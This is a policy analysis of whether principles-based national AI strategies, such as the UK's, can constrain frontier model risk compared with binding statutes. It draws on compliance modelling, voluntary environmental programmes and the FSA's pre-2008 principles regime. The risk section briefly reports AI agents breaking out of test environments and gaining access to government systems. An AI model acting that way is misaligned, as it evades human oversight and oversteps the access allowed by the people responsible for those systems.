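# Whether principles-based national AI strategies can constrain frontier model risk

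## What the two approaches are and how their effects can be compared

Governments have used two main approaches to influence the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Some publish a non-statutory strategy, a policy document that states principles for AI, such as safety or fairness, without making them legal duties. Others pass a binding statute, which places duties on the companies and sets legal consequences for breaching them. The United Kingdom has relied on a non-statutory strategy since 2023, while the European Union, South Korea and the US states of California, New York and Illinois have enacted binding statutes. Comparing the effects of the two approaches takes some care, because a company may change what it publishes without changing what it builds, and may do either for reasons unrelated to government.

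### Frontier models and the risks at issue

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The UK government's 2024 consultation response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, similarly defines frontier models as those that perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the capabilities of today's most advanced models. A developer here is a company that trains frontier models.

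Under such a definition, a model falls behind the frontier when a competitor releases a better one, even though the model itself has not changed. Legislators need a test that a company can apply to its own product, and New York's legislators chose a fixed amount of computing. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) gives the threshold in the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act as more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training. The heaviest duties fall on developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. A fixed threshold is easy to apply, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computing power. The UK government therefore favoured adjustable thresholds that combined computing power with tests of capability in risky areas.

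The risks at issue are misuse, loss of control and large-scale cyberattack. Misuse means using a model to cause harm. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) cited the head of MI5, the domestic security service, on rogue actors' interest in AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) uses "loss of control" to mean that autonomous AI systems evade human oversight. The committee reported that AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, have already broken out of test environments and gained access to government systems. Either misuse or loss of control can lead to a cyberattack. Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026) reported that two tools from the US developer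 OpenAI had broken the hardest hacking test of the UK's AI Security Institute in five hours. The institute is a safety institute, a government body that tests and studies advanced AI but does not regulate it. Bot Mutiny reported that New York's legislators reserved the term "catastrophic risk" for a single incident that could kill or seriously injure over fifty people or destroy property worth more than $1 billion.

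### Principles and rules, binding and non-binding

A principle is a broadly worded standard, such as "systems should be safe", that lets those who follow it decide how to meet it. A rule is a specific requirement, and an outsider can directly check whether it has been breached. Either can carry legal consequences or none, although policy debate often uses "principles-based" to mean voluntary and "rules" to mean law.

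| | Binding | Non-binding |
|---|---|---|
| **Principle** | UK data protection law: process personal data fairly and lawfully | UK AI strategy: systems should be safe, secure and robust |
| **Rule** | New York's RAISE Act: report a critical safety incident within 72 hours | UK request to seven developers in 2023: publish your safety policies before the AI Safety Summit |

A principle can be legally binding. In data protection law, the word "fairly" doesn't specify which steps a company must take, but the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, can act against a company that handles personal data unfairly. A specific request can also be voluntary. Before the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted in November 2023, the technology secretary wrote to seven frontier developers and asked them to publish their safety policies. Anyone could check whether a company had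 done so, but no law required it. According to the UK government, all seven complied.

Real statutes mix the two kinds of wording. New York will require large developers to publish a safety framework stating which capabilities they treat as dangerous and what they will do when a model reaches them. The duty to publish works as a rule, since a missing framework is easy to notice, but whether the contents are good enough is a much more open question. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, contains a defence of such laws on the ground that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can track, so mandated transparency is the right place to start. Flexible wording is thus compatible with a statute, so the case for it cannot by itself justify leaving principles without legal force.

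### The UK white paper as the model case

The clearest example of a non-statutory strategy is the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper, the form in which UK ministers set out policy before any legislation. Ministers named five principles:

- safety, which also takes in security and robustness
- transparency and explainability, to a degree that suits the use
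- fairness
- accountability, backed by sound governance
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful AI decision and obtain a remedy

The government addressed these principles to existing regulators, such as those for medicines, finance and communications, and left each to interpret them for its own sector. A principle would therefore affect a developer only after a regulator had used its existing powers to turn it into guidance or enforcement. Ministers did not require the regulators to act. They expected to introduce a duty to have "due regard" to the principles when parliamentary time allowed, but kept the option of dropping it if monitoring showed that regulators were applying the principles well without it. *United Kingdom*, by the law firm Baker McKenzie, summarises the policy as involving no new AI regulator, legislation or penalties.

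One reason ministers gave was that the risk of an AI system depends on its use. A chatbot poses different dangers when it summarises an article than when it gives medical advice, and ministers thought a sector regulator would understand the difference best. They also feared that rigid legal requirements would hold back innovation and slow the government's response to new technology. The complaint about rigidity applies more to detailed rules than to law in general, as data protection law shows. The worry about speed is stronger, because Parliament takes time to amend any statute, even a loosely worded one.

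Regulating AI by use works badly for frontier models, as the UK government conceded in February 2024. Its response gives a fictional example in which an accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool from a UK software company, which built it on a foreign developer's model. The model has learned biased patterns from old employment records. When a rejected applicant sues for discrimination, equality law usually applies to the accountancy firm, sometimes to the software company, and hardly ever to the developer that could have fixed the fault. No single regulator's remit covers general-purpose models either. The government concluded that the developers of these models had the least clear legal responsibilities, while their systems posed some of the greatest potential risks.

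It also predicted that every country would eventually need legislation aimed at the few developers of the most capable general-purpose systems. Those developers would have to follow the white paper's principles, perhaps through duties on transparency, risk management or corporate governance. This would have moved the same principles from non-binding to binding in the table above. But ministers would legislate only if existing safeguards had become inadequate, if they lacked confidence that all relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively, and if a mandate could reduce risk significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

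That legislation had not come by November 2026, when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The government has sought powers in a related area through an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, tabled on 19 October 2026. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to help the government learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it far more broadly, as a power to inspect and test AI companies worldwide. Much would depend on the secondary legislation that is to follow. Constantin reported that business secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a general frontier AI law on 6 December and opposed making independent testing before release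 a legal duty, because the country might lose access to the most advanced models.

### Other jurisdictions

Other governments have chosen instruments across the whole range. The entries below for the three US states are current as of December 2026. Those for the other jurisdictions describe each instrument as originally adopted, and later amendments may have changed some details.

| Jurisdiction | Main instrument | Legal force | Maximum penalty |
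|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI Promotion Act (2025) | Statute that sets policy goals and calls on companies to cooperate | None |
| Singapore | Model AI Governance Framework (2019; generative AI version 2024) | Voluntary guidance | None |
| India | AI Governance Guidelines (2025) | Voluntary guidance | None |
| Canada | Code of conduct for advanced generative AI (2023) | Voluntary commitment by signatories | None |
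| Australia | Guidance for AI Adoption (2025) | Voluntary guidance | None |
| European Union | AI Act (2024) | Binding statute | For providers of general-purpose models, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act (in force January 2026) | Binding statute | 30 million won, roughly $20,000 |
| California | SB 53 (in force January 2026) | Binding statute | $1 million |
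| New York | RAISE Act (in force 1 January 2027) | Binding statute, not yet in effect | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois | AI Safety Measures Act (in force 1 January 2027) | Binding statute, not yet in effect | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Japan's act shows that a parliament can pass a law about AI without binding developers in any way they would notice. Among the statutes that do bind them, maximum fines vary widely. A developer with $10 billion in annual turnover could face a fine of up to $300 million under the European formula. In the United States, all three states cap the penalty for a first violation at $1 million (DLA Piper, 2026). The cap for repeat violations is $3 million in both New York (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026) and Illinois (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort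 to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). For the smallest company that New York counts as a large developer, $3 million is about 0.6% of annual revenue.

The states differ more in what they demand. The Illinois act, signed in July 2026 despite the Trump administration's opposition to state AI laws, goes further than California's and New York's by requiring an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its audit and safety-framework duties start in January 2028, a year after the rest of the act takes effect (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). In November, EconoTimes reported that New York's attorney general had created a dedicated team to enforce the state's law (*New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Neither Illinois nor New York has an enforcement record yet, so direct evidence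 about binding statutes has to come from the European Union, South Korea and California.

### Levels of effect

Measures differ in how deeply they affect a company. The shallowest effect is on what a developer promises. Around the 2023 summit, for example, leading developers pledged to give the UK's safety institute priority access to their systems. This was a voluntary commitment, meaning a public promise that no law obliges a developer to make or keep. The next level is what a developer publishes, such as the seven safety policies of 2023.

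At a deeper level, a measure may change a developer's practices, meaning the routine work of its staff. Pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders examine a model before its release, counts as such a change if the developer actually hands the model over. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that the UK institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, following work with leading developers and the US government. At the deepest level, a measure may change a developer's decisions about training and release. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for about nine months, citing the danger of misuse. In October 2026 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, addressed such decisions when he told companies not to release a system whose risks they could not adequately control.

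Success at one level may not lead to success at the next. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to models before release nor disclosure of incidents. It also does not guarantee action when a company and the public authorities disagree about safety, which is when a government most needs to affect a decision.

### Changed conduct, lower risk and the counterfactual

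Even a changed decision is weak evidence of lower risk. Tests can miss a dangerous capability, and in 2024 the UK government declined to have its institute declare any system "safe" because it doubted that available techniques could justify that label. Each new model also tends to be more capable than the last, so a developer may test twice as thoroughly as before and still release something more dangerous. One company's caution does not bind its competitors, and nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download, once copies have spread. Counting disasters helps little, because incidents on the scale that New York's legislators had in mind are so rare that several years without one would look much the same under a good law, a bad law or no law.

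It is also hard to know what a developer would have done without the measure. All seven developers published safety policies after the UK asked, but the White House had already brokered voluntary commitments from leading companies. One of the seven, Anthropic, published its safety framework in September 2023, some weeks before the summit, and would very probably have done so without the UK's request. With GPT-2, conduct changed at the deepest level without any government measure. Counting every cautious act as a policy success would therefore credit governments with much that companies chose for themselves, whether from conviction, concern for reputation or fear of liability.

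Effects of one approach can also be wrongly credited to the other. UK ministers said in 2024 that they might legislate if voluntary measures failed, so a developer that keeps its promises to avoid a law is responding partly to the law it expects. Statutes can affect conduct outside their jurisdictions too. Davis Wright Tremaine argued that the three US state laws together form a de facto national standard, because developers operate in those states and nationwide. If a developer applies the same procedures worldwide, an improvement seen in Britain may owe more to California's law than to UK policy.

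Researchers can narrow the uncertainty by checking whether a practice began before the measure did, or by comparing companies inside and outside a law's scope. New York's revenue threshold will allow such a comparison from 2027, because frontier developers with revenue below $500 million must report incidents but need not publish a safety framework. But so few companies train frontier models that one company's change of policy could decide the result.

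## When unenforced rules change conduct: theory and studies of other industries

Other industries offer much larger samples than the handful of frontier developers. Since the 1990s, researchers have compared American factories that joined voluntary environmental schemes with those that didn't, sometimes thousands at a time. Whether the results apply to AI depends on how similar the incentives are, so this section begins with what a company stands to gain or lose by ignoring a standard.

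### The case for principles and the case for rules

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, illustrate the choice between rules and principles for regulating frontier models by contrasting a motorway speed limit with an instruction to "drive at a reasonable speed". A camera can prove that a driver broke the limit, but someone has to judge afterwards whether 60 miles per hour was reasonable in fog.

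Much of the case for principles is that regulators don't know enough to write good rules. They would need to know which behaviour makes a system safe, and many safety practices for frontier models are still immature. A principle leaves the method to developers, which employ many of the leading safety researchers and have unrestricted access to their own models. A principle such as "systems should be safe" also still applies after a new training technique appears, while a rule that names the old technique needs amending. Under a principle, a developer that finds a better safety measure can adopt it without waiting for a regulator to approve the change.

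Rules can also encourage box-ticking, in which a company satisfies the wording and ignores the purpose. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which fitted diesel cars with software that cut emissions to meet a precise standard during official tests and let them rise on the road. AI developers could do something similar if a rule named the exact test that a model must pass.

The case for rules is that companies can plan for them and regulators can enforce them cheaply. An inspector can check whether a developer ran a specified test. Deciding whether its testing was adequate takes far more expertise, much of it held by the companies, and the developer can always argue that its reading of "adequate" was fair. A cautious company may then do more than the regulator wanted and a bold one much less, with both believing they have complied.

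Schuett and colleagues favor principles for now, but they want governments to make them mandatory. Developers would have a legal duty to keep risks at an acceptable level, and regulators would closely supervise how they did so. Before releasing a new model, a developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. Some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. As good practice became clearer and regulators gained skill, more of the requirements would become rules. A few could be rules from the start, such as a list of the information that developers must report about each model.

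The proposal therefore gives little support to a non-statutory strategy like the UK's, although both start from broad principles. The proposal depends on seven assumptions. One is that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, which is why the principles need close supervision. Schuett and colleagues are unsure whether that assumption favours principles or rules, since a company that would abuse the freedom a principle allows might also look for loopholes in a rule. They say that relying more on rules might be better if any of the seven assumptions were wrong.

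Regulation can also move from rules to principles. US nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements and shifted towards principles from the 1990s, after finding that the requirements were burdensome and had failed to prevent major accidents such as Three Mile Island. Schuett and colleagues point out that the American military developed nuclear technology first, so regulators initially knew more than the industry. In AI, companies know more than regulators, which makes it harder to start with good rules.

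### A simple model of compliance

The wording of a standard affects how easily outsiders can prove a breach. Whether a company complies also depends on what happens after they prove it. A company that weighs only money will comply when

C ≤ p(F + R) + dL

where

- C is the cost of complying
- p is the chance that outsiders detect the breach
- F is the fine
- R is the loss of reputation, measured in money
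- d is the amount by which the breach raises the chance of a new law
- L is what that law would cost the company.

F is zero under a non-statutory strategy. A vague principle also tends to lower p, because a critic has to show both that the conduct happened and that it was wrong.

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion gets a worrying test result shortly before a release, and delaying to investigate would cost it $500 million. The developer estimates the chance of detection at 0.5 and the reputational loss at $100 million. It expects its own conduct to have almost no effect on future legislation, so d is near zero. These figures are illustrative.

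| Fine for releasing anyway | Expected loss | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 × $100m = $50m | Release |
| $1m | 0.5 × $101m = $50.5m | Release |
| 3% of revenue, or $1.5bn | 0.5 × $1,600m = $800m | Delay |

The $1 million fine equals the cap on a first violation in California, New York and Illinois, and the 3% fine equals the European Union's maximum for general-purpose models. In this example the smaller fine adds half a million dollars to the expected loss, a thousandth of the cost of the delay, so legal force adds very little without a large penalty. The fine would have to reach $900 million, or 1.8% of revenue, before delay became the cheaper choice.

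Even a large maximum fine may not deter the developer. It would release the model despite the 3% penalty if it thought the chance of detection was below about 31%. It would also release the model if it expected the regulator to impose only a tenth of the maximum, since the expected loss would then be $125 million.

A statute with a small fine can still matter if it changes the other terms. Incident-reporting duties and whistleblower protections raise the chance of detection, and customers may think worse of a company for breaking the law than for breaking a promise. If a law with a $1 million fine raised p to 0.9 and R to $500 million, the expected loss would be about $451 million, close to but still below the cost of delay. Nearly all of the increase would come from the higher chance of detection and the greater damage to reputation.

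The model also suggests that voluntary standards will work better for cheap measures than for expensive ones. If publishing a safety framework costs $5 million, the $50 million at stake in reputation is enough to motivate a developer without a fine, but it is not enough to stop a release worth $500 million. That developers publish documents under a voluntary standard is therefore weak evidence that they would postpone a launch. Some managers would delay out of conviction, but a policy that relies on conviction will work only in companies whose managers have it.

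### Free-riding and races among rivals

The example set d near zero because legislators usually respond to an industry's general conduct, or to a disaster, so one company's restraint seldom decides whether a law passes. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. Each company therefore has a reason to free-ride, relying on the others' good behaviour to keep legislators away.

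Suppose five developers would each lose $2 billion under a new law, and a breach of a standard by any one of them raises the chance of that law by five percentage points. The developer in breach expects to lose $100 million from the added threat, and the five together expect to lose $500 million. Adding the $50 million in expected reputational damage brings the expected loss to $150 million for that developer and $550 million for the industry. The industry as a whole would therefore prefer a delay that cost $500 million, but the developer making the decision would still release.

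Free-riding should be weaker among a handful of developers than among hundreds of factories, because a serious failure at one developer could prompt legislation almost by itself. But even in a tiny industry, d will be small if companies expect a law, or expect none, whatever they do. The threat also may not worry every developer, since one that already tests its models thoroughly might welcome a law that forced the same expense on its rivals.

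Competition also raises C. Schuett and colleagues note that companies may sacrifice safety if they think the winner of a race will take most of the market. Suppose that $400 million of the $500 million cost of delay is business that rivals would capture during the delay. If every rival also had to wait, the cost would fall to $100 million, and a fine of $100 million would be enough to make delay worthwhile at the same chance of detection. A statute that binds all competitors can therefore reduce the cost of delay, which one company's promise can't do. The effect depends on each developer believing that the others, including those abroad, will comply.

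### Responsive regulation and the threat of law

Ayres and Braithwaite (1995), in *Responsive Regulation*, argue that persuasion and punishment work best together. In their enforcement pyramid, regulators use advice and persuasion with most companies, at the base, and reserve the severest sanctions for the few at the top. According to *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement*, inspectors are supposed to begin gently, get tougher if a company resists, and soften again as soon as it starts to comply. A company that understands this sequence has a reason to cooperate before it is fined.

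A government with only a non-statutory strategy has just the base of this pyramid. It can threaten to legislate, but passing a law is much slower and less certain than an inspector's next letter. The UK government's 2024 warning that it might legislate is much weaker now that Jonathan Reynolds has rejected a general frontier AI law.

Governments have used such threats more successfully where they already had power over the companies. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) report that regulators in Japan and Europe can draw firms into voluntary environmental programmes by threatening stricter regulation. In Mexico's Clean Industry Program, a factory that earns a certificate can delay inspections and possible fines, which is a reward only because factories are inspected. Braithwaite acknowledges in his online summary, *Responsive Regulation*, that poor countries struggle to escalate against powerful corporations,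 and suggests that they escalate through networks instead of relying on the state alone. A rich country whose AI models come mostly from foreign developers faces a milder version of this problem.

Some evidence suggests that the threat of regulation changes conduct. Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton (2016), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs*, review an earlier study of the Strategic Goals Program, a voluntary scheme for American metal finishers. Participants did not at first cut pollution more than other firms, though they made relatively greater progress in later years. The threat of regulation helped explain the reductions in both groups. This complicates nearly every study in the field, because if participants and non-participants both respond to an expected law, comparing them will miss the law's effect and make voluntary action look weaker than it was. It would still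 be wrong to credit the scheme with reductions that came from the threat.

### Responsible Care and the chemical industry

The best-known test of self-regulation without penalties concerns American chemical companies. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole industry. The industry's main US trade association launched the Responsible Care programme in 1989 and made participation a condition of membership. Jennifer Nash, who has studied industry codes like this one, finds that trade associations impose them only in industries the public regards as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

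Responsible Care had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together covered more than a hundred management practices. The codes committed members to "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but left each company to decide how much. Members assessed their own progress every year and sent in a report signed by their chief executive, which no outside auditor had to check. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy allowed it to expel companies that persistently ignored the programme, but it had expelled none by the time of the main study. Competition law also limited how far rivals could punish one another.

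King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members reduced pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, to which US factories must by law report their emissions of listed chemicals. The sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, including years before the programme began. Between 130 and 160 of the firms were members at any one time. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with those expected for its size and branch of the industry.

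King and Lenox found no sign that membership helped. In two of their four main statistical models, members improved significantly more slowly than non-members. The other two models compared each firm or facility with its own record, which removes lasting differences between companies, and the gap was no longer statistically significant. They therefore warned against concluding that the programme did harm, but were more confident that it had not made members improve faster than non-members.

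Over the same ten years the industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. Members of Responsible Care improved no faster after the launch than before it, while the rest of the industry began improving faster. Someone who looked only at members' falling pollution after 1989 might have credited the programme. King and Lenox raise the possibility that it drew attention to the companies that had stayed out. Lenox later attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

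The study has weaknesses. Companies with higher emissions for their size and sector were more likely to join, and members may have reported emissions more carefully than others, making them look dirtier at the start. The models explained only a small part of the variation between firms. But the finding has held up reasonably well. Griffiths and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado that likewise found no greater improvement among members. The Australian National University's *Policing Pollution* (1994) had identified collective action problems in the programme before the American results appeared.

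King and Lenox's explanation is that membership could act as a smoke screen. A polluting company could display the same badge as a clean one, which made it harder for outsiders to tell them apart. By 2002, the Duke Chronicle reported, the industry had replaced the programme's old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King observes that effective schemes tend to have impartial checks on compliance and some outside pressure, from campaign groups or the threat of regulation.

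Like these companies, frontier developers share a reputation and set their own safety targets. There are far fewer of them, so a laggard is easier to notice. But the study could not have been done without the chemical industry's compulsory public register of emissions, and AI has no comparable measure of how much risk each model creates. A developer is also more tempted to break its promises if a few months' delay could lose it the lead, a pressure that makers of industrial chemicals rarely feel as strongly.

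American nuclear power is closer to AI in having few firms. Its operators police themselves through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which King and Lenox, drawing on work by the scholar Joseph Rees, describe as highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. Regulation limited economic competition between the operators, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed the scheme. The institute twice shared its assessment of an operator with the commission, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Rees's evidence is a detailed case history without a comparison group, so it can't separate the institute's influence from the regulator's. AI developers, by contrast, compete intensely, and those in Britain have no equivalent of the commission backing their promises.

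### The 33/50 programme

In 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced a more specific voluntary standard, the 33/50 programme, which invited companies to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Companies could win public recognition and awards, and faced no penalty for missing the targets. Those that joined accounted for a large share of toxic emissions, according to Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*, so the programme had the potential to reduce emissions substantially.

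That gain was hard to measure because the targets used 1988 as their baseline, three years before the programme began. A company that joined in 1991 could count reductions it had already made. Manufacturers were also already having to phase out two of the 17 chemicals, which damage the ozone layer. Falling releases alone are therefore weak evidence of the programme's effect.

Evaluations have reached different conclusions. According to the review by Griffiths and colleagues, Khanna and Damon (1999) found that participants cut toxic emissions more than non-participants did, but by less than the programme's goal. Vidovic and Khanna found little evidence of such a difference, which they attributed mainly to the early reductions. Gamper-Rabindran (2006) found that participation did not lower releases in most industries. Bi and Khanna (2012) argued that part of the confusion came from treating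 a whole firm as a participant when only some of its factories had taken part. They used the records for 1988 to 1995 to identify participants factory by factory.

The more favourable evidence comes from *Inducing Pollution Prevention Adoption*, which found that participants in a voluntary scheme were 38% more likely than non-participants to adopt pollution prevention practices, and that those that adopted them reduced their releases of the targeted chemicals by 52%. The analysis used data on individual facilities and accounted for companies choosing whether to join. If the estimates are right, the scheme changed routine practice inside factories as well as what companies promised.

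Enforcement seems to have played a part in the favourable results too. Griffiths and colleagues report that Innes and Sam (2008) and Bi and Khanna both found that factories inspected before the programme were more likely to join it and more likely to reduce pollution as part of it. The EPA ran 33/50 without penalties, but it enforced other environmental laws against the same plants, so a manager who had recently met an inspector had reason to value the agency's goodwill.

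Carrión-Flores, Innes and Sam (2013) found that industries with higher participation in the voluntary 33/50 programme later produced fewer patent applications. A numerical target with a near deadline may have favoured quick fixes over research, so the finding is weaker evidence about broad principles than about voluntary targets of this kind. Still, it is evidence against assuming that loose standards will encourage innovation simply because they are voluntary.

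The 33/50 results suggest that voluntary requests can succeed when the required change is affordable and easy to measure. A factory could often switch solvents or tighten its processes, sometimes saving money. The nearest equivalents in AI are steps like publishing test results or setting up a channel for reporting flaws. Asking a developer to withhold a finished model is different because the developer gives up revenue and may lose customers to a rival.

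### Invitations from a regulator

State governments in the US have run similar schemes, and some have worked. Bui and Kapon (2012), also in the review by Griffiths and colleagues, compared facilities in states with voluntary pollution prevention programmes to those in states without them. They found that the average facility's yearly toxic releases were 10% to 15% lower in the states with programmes. Because the comparison covered whole states, it could also include effects on facilities that never joined.

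Griffiths and colleagues looked for such effects in Ohio. In September 2007 the state's environmental agency invited 100 of its largest emitters to join the Tox-Minus Initiative. Companies that accepted chose their own five-year goals and received publicity and technical help in return. Of the 100, 44 joined, as did nine facilities that had not been invited. Griffiths and colleagues matched participants with similar non-participants and compared their air emissions before and after the programme, between 2003 and 2012.

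An invitation led to a significant fall in a facility's emissions, whether or not the facility joined. Facilities seem to have taken a letter from the regulator as a sign that it was watching them. However, participants cut emissions already subject to the federal Clean Air Act by significantly more than non-participants did. All 53 participants supplied information for the first progress report, but only 42 did so for the second.

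The UK did something similar on a much smaller scale in 2023, when its technology secretary asked seven frontier developers for their safety policies. In both cases a public authority singled out the most important companies and asked them to act. But Ohio's agency was an environmental regulator, and the plants it wrote to already had legal duties over some of the same emissions. The technology secretary had no comparable power over the AI companies, most of which were foreign. The secretary also wrote to all the leading developers, so the effect can't be measured against similar companies that received no letter.

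Other American programmes had mixed or poor results when researchers made a comparison, as this selection from the review by Griffiths and colleagues shows.

| Programme | Result for participants |
|---|---|
| Climate Wise | Improvement disappeared after one to two years |
| Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Registry | Emissions rose, while those of non-participants fell |
| Climate Challenge | No greater improvement than non-participants, and possibly worse performance |
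| Sustainable Slopes, for ski resorts | No difference from non-participants in the first five years |

The Climate Wise result suggests that evaluating AI commitments soon after companies make them could be misleading. An evaluation of Climate Wise at the end of the first year might have found a real improvement but missed its disappearance a year or so later.

### Self-policing under inspection

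Some firms keep their promises, and Short and Toffel (2010) studied when they do so in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*. Their sample was US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to self-policing, which meant looking for their own violations and reporting them to the EPA. The study examined whether those facilities then improved their compliance, and how regulators' behaviour affected the outcome.

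Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance, and when they had made the commitments without an explicit threat of sanctions. The two findings are consistent if inspection makes self-policing worthwhile, while a direct threat leads managers to make promises only to escape immediate trouble. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. A voluntary scheme may therefore have the least effect on the companies that most need to change.

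This qualifies the idea that self-regulation works under a threat of law. In the model above, any threat that raises the expected cost of a breach should improve compliance. Short and Toffel found that how regulators apply pressure also matters, since managers may act partly from a sense of obligation that a crude threat can weaken. Regular observation seems to support that sense of obligation, at least in companies that already have it. Ayres and Braithwaite's inspectors similarly begin with persuasion while keeping the power to escalate.

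Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement. The facilities they studied promised to obey a law that already bound them, and inspectors could visit to check. By contrast, a frontier developer that promises the UK government to test its models for dangerous capabilities is not promising to obey an existing safety law, and it can decide how much of its testing outsiders see.

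## Principles-based financial regulation before 2008

British finance is a test case for broad principles that have the force of law. From December 2001 the Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised nearly all of Britain's banks, insurers and investment firms, and in the years before the financial crisis it described itself as a "principles-based regulator". Politicians in New York and Washington cited it as a model. In September 2007 a bank it supervised suffered Britain's first run on retail deposits since Victorian times, and within eighteen months the FSA had dropped the label.

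### Eleven principles with legal force

At the top of its rulebook the FSA placed eleven Principles for Businesses, paraphrased here.

| Principle | What a firm had to do |
|---|---|
| 1. Integrity | Act with integrity |
| 2. Skill, care and diligence | Use due skill, care and diligence |
| 3. Management and control | Take reasonable care to run its affairs responsibly, with adequate risk management |
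| 4. Financial prudence | Maintain adequate financial resources |
| 5. Market conduct | Observe proper standards in markets |
| 6. Customers' interests | Treat customers fairly |
| 7. Communications | Give clients clear information that does not mislead them |
| 8. Conflicts of interest | Manage conflicts fairly |
| 9. Relationships of trust | Take reasonable care that its advice is suitable |
| 10. Clients' assets | Protect the assets it holds for clients |
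| 11. Relations with regulators | Be open and cooperative with regulators |

Several of these could appear in a government's list of AI principles. But the FSA's Principles were binding rules, made under powers granted by Parliament. A firm needed the FSA's permission to do business. If it breached a Principle, the FSA could fine it, censure it publicly or withdraw the permission, even where no detailed rule covered the conduct. In June 2005, for example, the FSA made the US bank Citigroup pay nearly £14 million under Principles 2 and 3 for a trade that had disrupted European bond markets. The sum included Citigroup's profit from the trade.

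The FSA's first leaders assured firms that it would not punish them for breaching a Principle alone. But *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2010) reports that the share of the FSA's enforcement actions resting solely on Principles rose from 30% in 2006–07 to 44% in 2007–08. With a few exceptions, the FSA's fines remained lower than American ones.

Over the same period the FSA was cutting detailed rules. *FSA sets out future of regulation* (Langton, 2007) quotes its chief executive, John Tiner, telling the industry in April 2007 that the FSA had relied increasingly on principles for two years. Compliance Week reported that the FSA planned to reassess 80% of its rules by the end of 2008, and Investment Executive reported that a new rulebook on the treatment of customers would be about half as long as the old one. One of the FSA's reasons was that detailed rules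 had failed to stop firms from selling unsuitable products to the public.

Even so, the rulebook ran to several thousand pages, partly because European Union directives required detail. Anyone who blames the later failures on principles therefore has to explain why the detailed rules didn't prevent them.

### Risk-based supervision and the "light touch"

The FSA also practised risk-based supervision, which meant concentrating staff on the firms and problems that could do most harm. Supervisors carried out a full assessment of each important firm every few years and normally gave it a risk mitigation programme, a list of weaknesses to fix. Between assessments they were supposed to keep a "close and continuous" watch on the firm, largely through regular meetings with its managers.

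Black found that the FSA's Principles were hardly connected to the system its supervisors used to assess risk. Separate teams had developed the two at about the same time. Supervisors measured risks against the FSA's statutory objectives, such as market confidence, and turned to the Principles only when they were considering punishment. A supervisor could therefore assess a bank without asking directly whether its financial resources were "adequate" under Principle 4.

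"Light touch" was a political slogan for the resulting style of supervision. Adair Turner, who became the FSA's chairman in September 2008, called it a caricature in *The Turner Review* (2009) and pointed out that the FSA had never used the term. He nevertheless described supervisors who checked whether a bank had suitable systems and reporting lines but left its managers to judge whether its strategy was sound. Politicians liked this style because London was competing with New York for international financial business.

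The FSA was much stricter with firms that sold products to the public. Under an initiative called Treating Customers Fairly, based almost entirely on Principle 6, firms had to show that they achieved six outcomes at every stage from designing a product to dealing with customers after the sale. They also had to send mystery shoppers to test their own sales staff. Black attributes the difference to the fact that ordinary customers vote and that retail business can't easily move abroad to escape a demanding regulator.

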